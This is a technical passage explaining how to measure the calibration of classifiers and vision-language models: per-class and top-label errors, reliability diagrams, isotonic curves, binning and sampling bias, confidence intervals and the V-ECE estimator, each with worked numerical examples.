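All the measures so far use only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. A matching model gives a probability to every caption, and the other probabilities can be miscalibrated even when the top one is calibrated. Suppose CLIP gives "heron" 0.6, "egret" 0.3 and "stork" 0.1 for each of 100 photographs, of which 60 show herons, 10 egrets and 30 storks. Its answer is always "heron", with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60%, so its ECE is zero. But its probability is 20 points too high for "egret" and 20 points too low for "stork".

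These errors matter when the right action depends on the less likely outcomes. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) describe two classifiers for a self-driving car that are given the same image. Both assign 0.9 to "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". Top-answer ECE treats the two outputs identically, although the car might need to respond differently.

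Per-class calibration error includes these probabilities. For each class $k$, it bins every image by the probability the model gave that class, whether or not the class was the model's answer. It then compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of images that truly belong to the class. Nixon and colleagues call their version static calibration error and average it over the $K$ classes:

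$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{mk}}{n}\left|\,\text{conf}_{mk} - \text{acc}_{mk}\,\right|$$

For the herons, egrets and storks, this is $(0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 \approx 0.13$. Kumar and colleagues square the gaps and let the tester give some classes more weight, which would suit a diagnostic model where a predicted 10% chance of an aggressive cancer matters more than a predicted 50% chance of a benign tumour. They call the result marginal calibration error (MCE), but in most other papers MCE stands for maximum calibration error.

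The equal-weight average gets smaller as the list of classes grows. The model's probabilities for an image add up to 1, and so do the true labels (1 for the right class and 0 for the rest), so the errors summed over all $K$ classes cannot exceed 2, and their average cannot exceed $2/K$. For 100 classes, that limit is 0.02. The 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 had a top-answer ECE of 16.53%, but its static calibration error cannot be above 2%. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, suggests that per-class error is intuitively at least as large as top-answer error, but this does not hold for the average. Per-class errors are comparable only between models tested on the same list of classes.

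Even a per-class error of zero does not guarantee that all the probabilities are right together. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class model that outputs six sets of probabilities equally often. Each row below is one set, and each cell gives the model's probability for a class, followed by how often that class is actually right:

| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
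| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The top probability is always 0.6, and the top class is correct 60% of the time on average, so top-answer ECE is zero. Per-class error is also zero. For example, when the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.1, the actual frequency is 0.2 in one row and 0.0 in the other, which averages to 0.1. Yet in every row, two of the three probabilities are wrong by 0.1.

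Whole-vector calibration error would detect this, because it pools only images for which the model gave the same, or nearly the same, full set of probabilities. It is the most demanding of these measures and the least practical. With many classes, most bins would be empty because there are so many possible combinations of probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, consider whole-vector calibration infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes.

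Gupta and Ramdas propose a more modest change, which is to compute the gaps separately for each answer the model gives. Yes-or-no questions about images show why this helps. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions and "no" to another 100, always with a confidence of 0.8. If 60 of the "yes" answers and all 100 "no" answers are right, overall accuracy is 80% and ECE is zero. But the model is 20 points overconfident when it says "yes" and 20 points underconfident when it says "no", so the separated error is 0.2. (Vaicenavicius and colleagues state that the different definitions of calibration coincide for two classes, but this example shows that top-answer calibration is still weaker.)

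The same thing happens in real classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found that predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 had an overall accuracy close to their mean confidence of 0.545. But accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another. Across four network designs, the separated error was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues replaced each confidence score with the observed accuracy of predictions with similar scores. This cut ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the separated error fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Part of the separated error is probably noise, since dividing predictions by class as well as by confidence leaves few in each group.

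Gupta and Ramdas call their measure top-label ECE. Other papers, including *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use that name for the ordinary top-answer version, so readers have to check which formula a paper used.

The choice of measure also depends on the model's output. Matching models give a probability for every caption, so all these measures are possible in principle. An answering model that writes free text usually gives one confidence score for one answer, which allows only top-answer ECE and the other summaries of its gaps. With multiple-choice questions, the model gives a probability for each option letter, but "A" means something different in every question. Computing the error separately for each letter can reveal a bias towards certain positions in the list, but it cannot show whether the model is overconfident about a particular subject, such as herons.

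## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

### Points, gap bars and counts

A reliability diagram plots the per-bin gaps that ECE averages. The diagram for the 1,000 answers in the worked example is a square with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks perfect calibration. Each bin has one point at its mean confidence and its accuracy: (0.55, 0.60), (0.65, 0.55), (0.75, 0.60), (0.85, 0.65) and (0.95, 0.75). The first point is slightly above the diagonal and the other four are below it.

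A gap bar is a vertical line from a bin's point to the diagonal, and its length is the bin's absolute gap. The five bars here have lengths of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20. The maximum calibration error is the length of the longest bar, and the ECE is the weighted average length.

Many papers, including the one by Guo and colleagues, show each bin's accuracy as a column instead of a point. Empty bins then need their own marking, because a column of height zero can also mean that every answer in the bin was wrong. The left half of the example would be empty, since the model never gave a confidence below 0.5.

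Plotting a bin at its midpoint rather than at its mean prediction distorts the gap in the diagram, as it does in the calculation. Kängsepp and colleagues give an example from a two-class problem, where the bin from 0 to 0.1 has a mean prediction of 0.02 and an observed frequency of 0.08, a gap of 0.06. Plotted at the midpoint of 0.05, the bin would appear only 0.03 from the diagonal. A perfectly calibrated bin with a mean prediction and observed frequency of 0.08 would also appear 0.03 away.

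To fix column diagrams, they slope the top of each column upwards at 45 degrees so that it passes through the bin's true point. The top is then parallel to the diagonal, and the vertical distance between them equals the gap everywhere in the bin.

The diagram also needs a histogram beneath it showing the number of answers in each bin, here 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram alone doesn't show what share of the answers each bin holds. Suppose the model gave ten more answers at confidence 0.35 and got eight right. Their gap bar would be 0.45 long, more than twice as long as any other, but their bin would add less than half a percentage point to ECE, while the top bin contributes about eight points. If one bin holds nearly all the answers, a logarithmic scale on the histogram keeps the small counts visible.

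### How far chance can move a point

A bin's accuracy comes from a limited number of answers, so some of its distance from the diagonal may be chance. If the answers are independent, a rough 95% interval for the true accuracy, in the notation of the ECE formula, is

$$\text{acc}_m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m}}$$

At an accuracy of 0.8, the interval extends about 0.25 either way for ten answers and 0.025 for a thousand.

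The formula fails for small bins with accuracy near 0 or 1. If all ten answers in a bin are right, it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0.72 to 1 in that case.

Bröcker and Smith approach the problem from the other direction. Their consistency bars show how far each point would typically stray from the diagonal if the model were perfectly calibrated. A simple version of their method works as follows:

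1. Keep the model's confidence scores and the bins.
2. Give each answer an artificial label, which is "right" with a probability equal to its confidence.
3. Compute the accuracy in each bin from these labels.
4. Repeat many times and mark the range that holds the middle 95% of each bin's accuracies.

When the scores within a bin are nearly equal, a formula gives almost the same result. It is the one above with the bin's mean confidence in place of its accuracy, and the bar is centred on the diagonal. For the 1,000 answers:

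| Mean confidence | Answers | Accuracy | 95% interval for true accuracy | 95% consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.46–0.74 | 0.41–0.69 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.56–0.74 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.68–0.82 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.81–0.89 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.93–0.97 |

In the first bin, the interval for true accuracy includes 0.55, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration. They are also compatible with nine points of overconfidence, so the point above the diagonal isn't evidence that the model is underconfident there. In the top bin, the interval ends at 0.79, far below 0.95, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The 0.65 bin is borderline because its interval ends at 0.648, which rounds to 0.65.

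Each 95% bar covers only one bin, so even a perfectly calibrated model has about a 23% chance that at least one of five points falls outside its bar, and about a 54% chance with fifteen. One point slightly outside is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but the three points far outside here are strong evidence.

These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, show that successive weather or wind-power outcomes are correlated, so even reliable forecasts can fall further from the diagonal than the usual bars allow. They study forecasts of continuous quantities rather than right and wrong answers, but a visual benchmark that asks several questions about each photograph has a similar problem. Suppose the 400 answers in the top bin concern 80 photographs,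 five each, and the five are always right or wrong together. The bin then has only as much information as 80 independent answers, and its interval widens from 0.71–0.79 to 0.66–0.84. Real answers will usually be less correlated than this. A tester can account for the correlation by resampling whole photographs, with all their questions, to estimate the intervals.

### The isotonic diagram

The picture can also depend on where the bins begin and end. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. Their alternative lets the data set the bins. It assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and finds the rising curve that fits the labels best. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. (Kernel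 smoothing, which gives nearby answers more weight than distant ones, is another way to avoid fixed bins.)

The fitting procedure is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It sorts the answers by confidence and takes each label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, as a first estimate of accuracy. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one to its left, the algorithm pools the two and gives both their average. With eight answers, it works like this:

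| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After first pooling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After second pooling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| After third pooling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The first drop is between the right answer at confidence 0.60 and the wrong one at 0.65, so the algorithm pools them and gives both an estimate of 0.50. The next drop is between 0.80 and 0.85. Pooling those two answers also gives 0.50, which is lower than the estimate of 1 at 0.75, so the algorithm pools all three. Two of the three are right, so each gets 2/3. The estimates no longer fall as confidence rises, so the algorithm stops.

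Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the share of correct answers in that bin. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) therefore describes the method as binning with boundaries that adapt to the data. In the 1,000-answer example, the method would merge only the first two of the five points, where accuracy drops from 0.60 to 0.55. The merged bin would have 85 correct answers out of 150, an accuracy of 0.57.

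The Niamey study's reliability curve for rain forecasts from a leading European system is a real example. The fitted chance of rain was 12.5% for forecasts between 17% and 38%, and 48% for forecasts between 40% and 81%. Forecasts at the top of the second range were much too high, and within that range a higher forecast did not indicate a higher chance of rain.

There is good evidence that the isotonic curve is more accurate than a binned one. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan compared the two on simulated forecasts in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an earlier version of the paper. The binned diagrams used 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or bins with equal numbers of forecasts. The isotonic estimate had the smallest squared error at every sample size. But all the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so the true curve always rose, as the isotonic method assumes. Kängsepp and colleagues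 also found in their experiments that isotonic curves were typically closer to the truth than binned ones.

The assumption that accuracy rises with confidence can fail, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that isotonic regression then gives suboptimal results. Suppose a parser has recorded 50 correct answers at confidence 0.009 instead of 0.9. A binned diagram would show them as an isolated point in the top left corner, which is easy to notice. The isotonic fit would pool them with less accurate answers at higher confidence. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that such violations appear as flat segments in the fit, so a long flat segment is a reason to draw the binned diagram as well.

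The curve is also unreliable at its ends. In the example with eight answers, the estimate of 0 is based on one answer and the estimate of 1 on two. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add one of two kinds of band. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the curve would fall if the model were calibrated. A confidence band surrounds the curve and shows where the true accuracy might be. Their method for both bands assumes that the answers are independent, or at least that their order doesn't matter.

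Free software draws both types of diagram. The R function *ReliabilityDiagram* returns the mean forecast, observed frequency, consistency limits and count for each bin, which are the figures to publish alongside the plot. The Python function documented in scoringrules' *Visualization* draws the isotonic version, by default with a 95% consistency band from 100 resamples. With so few, each edge of the band depends on the two or three most extreme resamples, so using 1,000 or more would be sensible.

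### Common shapes and what they support

If the whole curve lies below the diagonal, the model is overconfident at every confidence level it uses. A horizontal line at the accuracy a user needs shows which bins are accurate enough to accept without a check. Under the earlier cost rule, where a human check costs 1 and an uncaught mistake costs 5, accepting an answer unchecked is better only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. None of the five points in the 1,000-answer example reaches 0.8, and even in the top bin the interval for true accuracy ends at 0.79. On this evidence, a person should check every answer, including those at 95% confidence.

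If the curve is above the diagonal throughout, the model is underconfident. A curve entirely above or below the diagonal doesn't identify the cause, because overly strict grading lowers the whole curve and overly lenient grading raises it.

A curve that crosses the diagonal shows a model that is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. If the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, the model's confidence varies more than its accuracy, so its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high. If it starts below and ends above, the reverse is true. Temperature scaling can't correct both sides of a crossing curve. Dividing the raw scores by a number above 1 lowers every confidence score, which reduces the error where the model is overconfident but increases it where the model is underconfident.

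Sometimes nearly all the answers fall in the top bin. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 70% of them are right, and the other 50 are spread evenly over four lower bins. The top point is precise, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.73, but the others have about 12 answers each, and their intervals can extend almost 0.3 either way. This diagram shows only that answers at around 95% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A line through all five points would make the rest of the curve look more certain than it is. Splitting the top bin into the distinct values the model used, such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, may show more.

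These readings apply to diagrams of confidence in the chosen answer. Diagrams for yes-or-no outcomes often plot the predicted probability of "yes" instead, and there a point below the diagonal means that the model predicts "yes" too strongly. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) read two sets of solar flare forecasts this way, as overprediction, in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. At low probabilities, the same forecasts can show overprediction of "yes" and underconfidence in the chosen answer. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flare and flares follow 2% of the time, the point is below the diagonal. But the implied answer, "no flare", has confidence 0.9 and is right 98% of the time, so the forecaster is underconfident in it.

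Neither kind of diagram shows a matching model's full set of probabilities. For three classes, Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw arrows inside a triangle, each running from the mean prediction in a bin to the observed class frequencies. To use this method on CIFAR-10, they first merge its ten classes into three groups.

For a single confidence score, though, the ordinary diagram can separate models that every summary number so far treats as equal. Suppose two models each give 500 answers at confidence 0.60 and 500 at 0.85:

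| | Accuracy at 0.60 | Accuracy at 0.85 | Overall accuracy | Signed error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.10 |

Models A and B also have root-mean-square and maximum calibration errors of 0.10. But their errors have opposite signs at each confidence level, so Model A's line crosses the diagonal from above and Model B's crosses it from below. The cost rule accepts both models' answers at 0.85 confidence. Model A gets 125 of these answers wrong, which costs 625 units, more than the 500 it would cost to check them all. Model B gets 25 wrong, which costs 125 units.

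## How bins and sample size change the measured error

ECE depends on the bins and the number of test answers as well as the model, so two people can correctly compute different values for the same model. Wide bins make ECE too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. Small samples make it too high, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error.

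### Wide bins hide error

Suppose half the answers in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. The model is 10 points underconfident on the first half and 10 points overconfident on the second, so its true calibration error is 0.10. But the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its measured gap is 0. This underestimate is called binning bias, and narrower bins can reduce it but more data would not. Splitting this bin at 0.85 would give two bins, each with a gap of 0.10.

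Gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel within a bin only if they have opposite signs, so binning bias arises only in bins where the accuracy curve crosses the diagonal. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, even a single bin gives the true calibration error, provided there are enough answers.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove that $B$ equal-width bins lower the measured error by at most $(1+L)/B$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the accuracy curve. This reduction is called binning bias. Across a bin of width $1/B$, confidence changes by at most $1/B$ and accuracy by at most $L/B$, so the gap between them changes by at most $(1+L)/B$. If accuracy never changes faster than confidence, $L$ is at most 1, and ten bins lower the measured error by at most 0.2.

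### Small samples create error

Now suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, all its confidence scores are close to 0.8, and a tester sorts its answers into ten equally filled bins. The true calibration error is 0, but accuracy in each bin will differ a little from confidence by chance. If a bin has $n_m$ answers at confidence $p$, this difference roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$. The average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. With $n$ answers in $B$ equally filled bins, the expected ECE is therefore

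$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,B}{\pi\,n}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated model has confidence near 0.8 and its 1,000 answers are split evenly into ten bins of 100, each bin's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04 and the expected ECE is about 0.03. With 100 answers, each bin has ten and the expected ECE is about 0.10. This sampling bias halves when the number of answers quadruples, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10,000 answers. The bias is smaller at high confidence: with 1,000 answers at 0.95 confidence, the expected ECE is 0.017.

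Sampling bias also shrinks as the real error grows. The table applies the same approximation to models that are overconfident by the same amount in all ten bins:

| True calibration error | Expected ECE, 1,000 answers | Expected ECE, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.106 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.116 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.142 |

Expected calibration error averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. If a bin's true gap is large compared with the noise, chance seldom reverses its sign, so upward and downward errors average out. When the true gap is small, chance differences in either direction tend to increase the measured error. With 100 answers, models with true calibration errors of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 are almost impossible to tell apart.

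Sampling bias is worst for well-calibrated models, including those just recalibrated. It also distorts comparisons between test sets of different sizes. A model that is equally well calibrated on 200 medical images and 5,000 holiday photographs will usually appear worse calibrated on the medical images.

One of the two biases raises the measured error and the other lowers it, and either can be larger. Futami and Fujisawa conclude that ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error, even on average.

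### How many bins to use

More bins reduce binning bias but increase sampling bias. In Futami and Fujisawa's analysis, with $B$ bins and $n$ answers, the upper bound on binning bias is proportional to $1/B$ and the upper bound on sampling bias to $\sqrt{B/n}$. The sum of these bounds is smallest when $B$ grows as the cube root of $n$. With eight times as many answers, the best number of bins only doubles, and the bound on the total bias halves.

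This result shows how the number of bins should grow with the number of answers, but it is a poor guide to how many bins to use. For equal-width bins and a slope of at most 1, the upper bound is smallest at about 23 bins for 1,000 answers, but it is still 0.27 there, far larger than most calibration errors. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, binning adds no bias, so fewer bins are better.

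Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the combined bias by simulation. A real model's true calibration error is unknown, so they built artificial models whose error they could calculate. For each of ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidence scores and another to accuracy as a function of confidence. These curves determine the artificial model's true calibration error. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets at each sample size and compared the average estimate with the true value. They used root-mean-square calibration error rather than ECE, so their figures do not apply exactly to ECE.

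Researchers have found that the best number of bins grows with sample size, and that estimates of calibration error are most biased when the model is perfectly calibrated. With 5,000 answers, the standard estimate for such a model could still be 2 percentage points too high. With 200 answers, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence scores are distributed.

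In a separate simulation, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and false alarms allowed 5% of the time, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, would be too small to detect a 2% error under these conditions.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a sweep estimator, which uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with one bin and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They used different estimators to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The standard estimator led to the same choice as the fitted true error for three classifiers, and the sweep estimator for seven. However, all their fitted accuracy curves rise with confidence, so the sweep estimator's main assumption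 was true by construction. The sweep estimator also tended to use too many bins for perfectly calibrated models, where four or fewer worked best.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence. Equal-count bins divide the answers, sorted by confidence, into groups of equal size. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets and for every binned estimator they tried. A confident model puts most of its answers in the top equal-width bin, so the other bins are nearly empty and the accuracy measured in them is very noisy. The advantage of equal-count bins was smallest on ImageNet, where the scores were less concentrated near 1.

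Part of this advantage of equal-count bins comes from squaring the gaps. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 950 answers at a confidence around 0.95 and 50 answers spread evenly over four lower bins of width 0.1. By the normal approximation, root-mean-square error is about 0.029 with these five equal-width bins and 0.017 with five equal-count bins. Expected ECE is instead lower with equal-width bins, at 0.010 compared with 0.013 for equal-count bins. The four small bins have large gaps by chance, and these contribute much less to ECE because it weights them by their share of the answers without squaring them.

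Equal-count bins can also hide poor calibration at low confidence. In this example, the lowest equal-count bin would combine all 50 low-confidence answers with 150 answers near 0.95. A tester who wants to know whether low confidence scores are accurate needs equal-width bins in that range, and probably more answers. ECE is worth computing with both kinds of bins and with several bin counts. If the order of two models changes with the binning, the data do not support ranking them.

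### Stated confidence falls on round numbers

This kind of theory assumes that confidence varies continuously. But the confidences that models state are mostly round numbers, so ECE can depend heavily on whether a score on a bin boundary goes in the upper or lower bin.

Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to half its answers and 85% to the other half, and that 90% of the first half and 70% of the second are correct. If both halves fall in the same bin, ECE is 0.025. If the 80% answers fall in the next lower bin, ECE is 0.125, which is the true calibration error.

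Futami and Fujisawa define each bin to include its upper boundary but not its lower one, so a score of exactly 0 belongs to no bin. This gap is harmless for continuous scores, but a program that followed the definition literally would drop every answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

Under either rule, floating-point rounding can put a boundary score in the wrong bin. For example, 7 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.7, while 8 × 0.1 equals 0.8. If a program computes its boundaries this way and assigns boundary scores to the upper bin, 0.8 goes in the upper bin but 0.7 goes in the lower one. Storing stated confidences as whole percentages avoids the problem.

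Ties are a problem for equal-count bins. If 600 of 1,000 answers have a stated confidence of 90%, using ten equal-count bins splits those 600 among several bins according to their arbitrary order in the file. Splitting them into six bins of 100 multiplies their sampling bias by about 2.4, the square root of six, and has no benefit because all six bins have the same confidence. Some programs merge bins whose boundaries coincide, which mostly solves the problem.

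Giving each stated confidence value its own group, where there are enough answers, solves these problems and leaves no binning bias. A reasonable minimum is 100 answers per group, since the 95% interval for an accuracy of 0.8 is then about ±0.08. Testers can merge rarer values with the nearest common one, using a rule they set before looking at the accuracies. A table listing each value with its count and accuracy lets readers regroup the answers themselves.

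### Subtracting the sampling bias

If the error uses squared gaps, there is a simple correction for sampling bias. The expected squared gap in a bin is the real squared gap plus the variance of the bin's accuracy, and the data provide an estimate of this variance. The debiased estimator replaces each squared gap with

$$\left(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m\,(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}$$

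and takes the weighted average over bins. Suppose 86 of 100 answers at confidence 0.80 are right. The squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0012, which leaves 0.0024. The square root is 0.049, compared with an uncorrected gap of 0.06. A bin's corrected value can be negative, so the tester should add up all the bins before replacing a negative total with zero. The correction does nothing about binning bias.

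ECE estimates the absolute calibration error, and no correction can make such an estimate unbiased for every model. Berta and colleagues prove this with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. If its accuracy is $\theta$, its true calibration error is $|\theta - 0.5|$. The expected value of any estimate based on $n$ right-or-wrong labels is a polynomial in $\theta$. The graph of $|\theta - 0.5|$ has a sharp corner at $\theta = 0.5$, which no polynomial has, so every estimate is biased for some values of $\theta$.

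### Confidence intervals

A useful first check is to estimate the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test. The tester can generate artificial labels as for consistency bars, but compute ECE from each set instead of each bin's accuracy. For the model with scores near 0.8 and ten equally filled bins, 95% of the simulated values would be below about 0.044 with 1,000 answers and about 0.14 with 100. An ECE of 0.04 from 1,000 answers is therefore compatible with perfect calibration.

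To get a range for the true error, which this check does not give, testers usually use the bootstrap. They draw answers at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. They repeat this many times, compute ECE on each new set, and report the middle 95% of the values.

For ECE, the bootstrap adds to the sampling bias. The original test set already contains chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, and each resampled set adds new ones of about the same size. In the example with 1,000 answers, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is 0.032 on the original answers and about 0.045 on the resampled ones. ECE cannot be negative, so the bootstrap interval will almost never reach zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

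Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, derive an interval for root-mean-square calibration error. They start with a debiased estimate of the squared error. The estimate's random variation shrinks faster with sample size when the model is calibrated, so one standard formula cannot cover both calibrated and miscalibrated models. Their method uses the formula for a miscalibrated model, adjusted so that the interval contains no negative values. It then adds zero to the interval if the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated model.

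Researchers tested their 90% intervals for calibration error on simulated data, using 1,000 datasets of 100 answers at each of many levels of miscalibration. Their intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the error was small. Two other resampling methods were reliable but gave wider intervals.

The choice of interval method changed the conclusion about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. The model's estimated calibration error was 4.52%, and the bootstrap interval of 2.97% to 11.30% suggests that it is miscalibrated. The interval from Sun and colleagues, 0 to 8.27%, includes zero, so the test was too small to settle whether the model is well calibrated.

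Larger test sets allow firmer conclusions. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the estimated error was 5.20% after temperature scaling, with an interval of 4.26% to 5.99%. For a version trained with focal loss, a modified training objective, it was 7.66%, with an interval of 6.80% to 8.43%. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This method's guarantee applies to large samples and assumes that confidence scores cover their whole possible range and that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. Confidences stated as a few round numbers don't meet these conditions, so the tester can report an interval for the accuracy at each stated value.

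### V-ECE

V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues introduced in 2026, targets the same absolute error as ECE but uses no bins and avoids the upward bias. It first estimates whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, and then measures the size of the error on different answers:

1. Divide the test answers into five parts.
2. Use four parts to fit a recalibration function, which predicts accuracy from confidence.
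3. For each answer in the fifth part, compare the predicted accuracy with the confidence. If the predicted accuracy is lower, record confidence minus correctness (1 or 0). If it is higher, record correctness minus confidence.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average all the recorded values.

Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8, its true accuracy at that level is 0.7, and the recalibration function predicts 0.65. The function correctly predicts that accuracy is below confidence, so each right answer contributes −0.2 to the average and each wrong one contributes 0.8. The average is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.10, which is the true gap. The function's error of 0.05 doesn't affect this result because only the direction of its prediction matters. If the true accuracy were 0.8, the average would be 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The expected average for a perfectly calibrated model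 is therefore zero, whatever the function predicts.

If the function gets the direction wrong, the recorded values are negative on average, which lowers the estimate. On average, V-ECE is therefore no higher than the true calibration error, though a single estimate can be too high by chance. Replacing negative estimates with zero, as Berta and colleagues do, slightly weakens this guarantee.

They compared estimators on 176 two-class models that make predictions from tables of data. To obtain a known true error, they fitted a separate model to the real outcomes, treated its predictions as the true probabilities, and drew new labels from them. Their detailed results include the following figures (the main text gives slightly different ones):

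| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true error | Estimates above the true error | Rank correlation with the true order of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| ECE, 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| V-ECE, default | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |
| V-ECE with a three-parameter curve | 0.84 | 24% | 0.68 |

V-ECE was closer to the true error, but ordinary ECE with equal-width bins was better at ranking models on the same dataset. If sampling bias raises every model's ECE by a similar amount, the ranking does not change. V-ECE is therefore more useful for estimating the size of a model's error than for comparing models' calibration.

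The default version fits 40 sets of decision trees and takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 answers on a laptop. The version with a three-parameter curve takes a few milliseconds and was at least as accurate here. For squared error, the main text reports that V-ECE is significantly better than the debiased estimator, but the detailed results show the debiased estimator slightly ahead, with no significant difference.

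None of the models in this comparison was a vision-language model, and most had small errors, with a median of 0.012. The method needs only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer, so a tester can apply it to either kind of vision-language model, but its accuracy on those models is still unknown.

### A tiny change in confidence can change the true error

A tiny change in a model's confidence scores can cause a large change in its true calibration error, and better estimators cannot fix this because the problem is in the definition. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.5 to every answer, and half its answers are right. Accuracy at confidence 0.5 is 50%, so the true calibration error is 0. If the confidence rises to 0.501 for the right answers and falls to 0.499 for the wrong ones, accuracy is 100% at 0.501 and 0% at 0.499. The true calibration error is then 0.499, although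 each score moved by only 0.001.

Assumptions about the slope of the accuracy curve exclude this discontinuity. In the example, accuracy rises by 1 while confidence rises by 0.002, a slope of 500, so Futami and Fujisawa's bound on binning bias would be useless for any practical number of bins.

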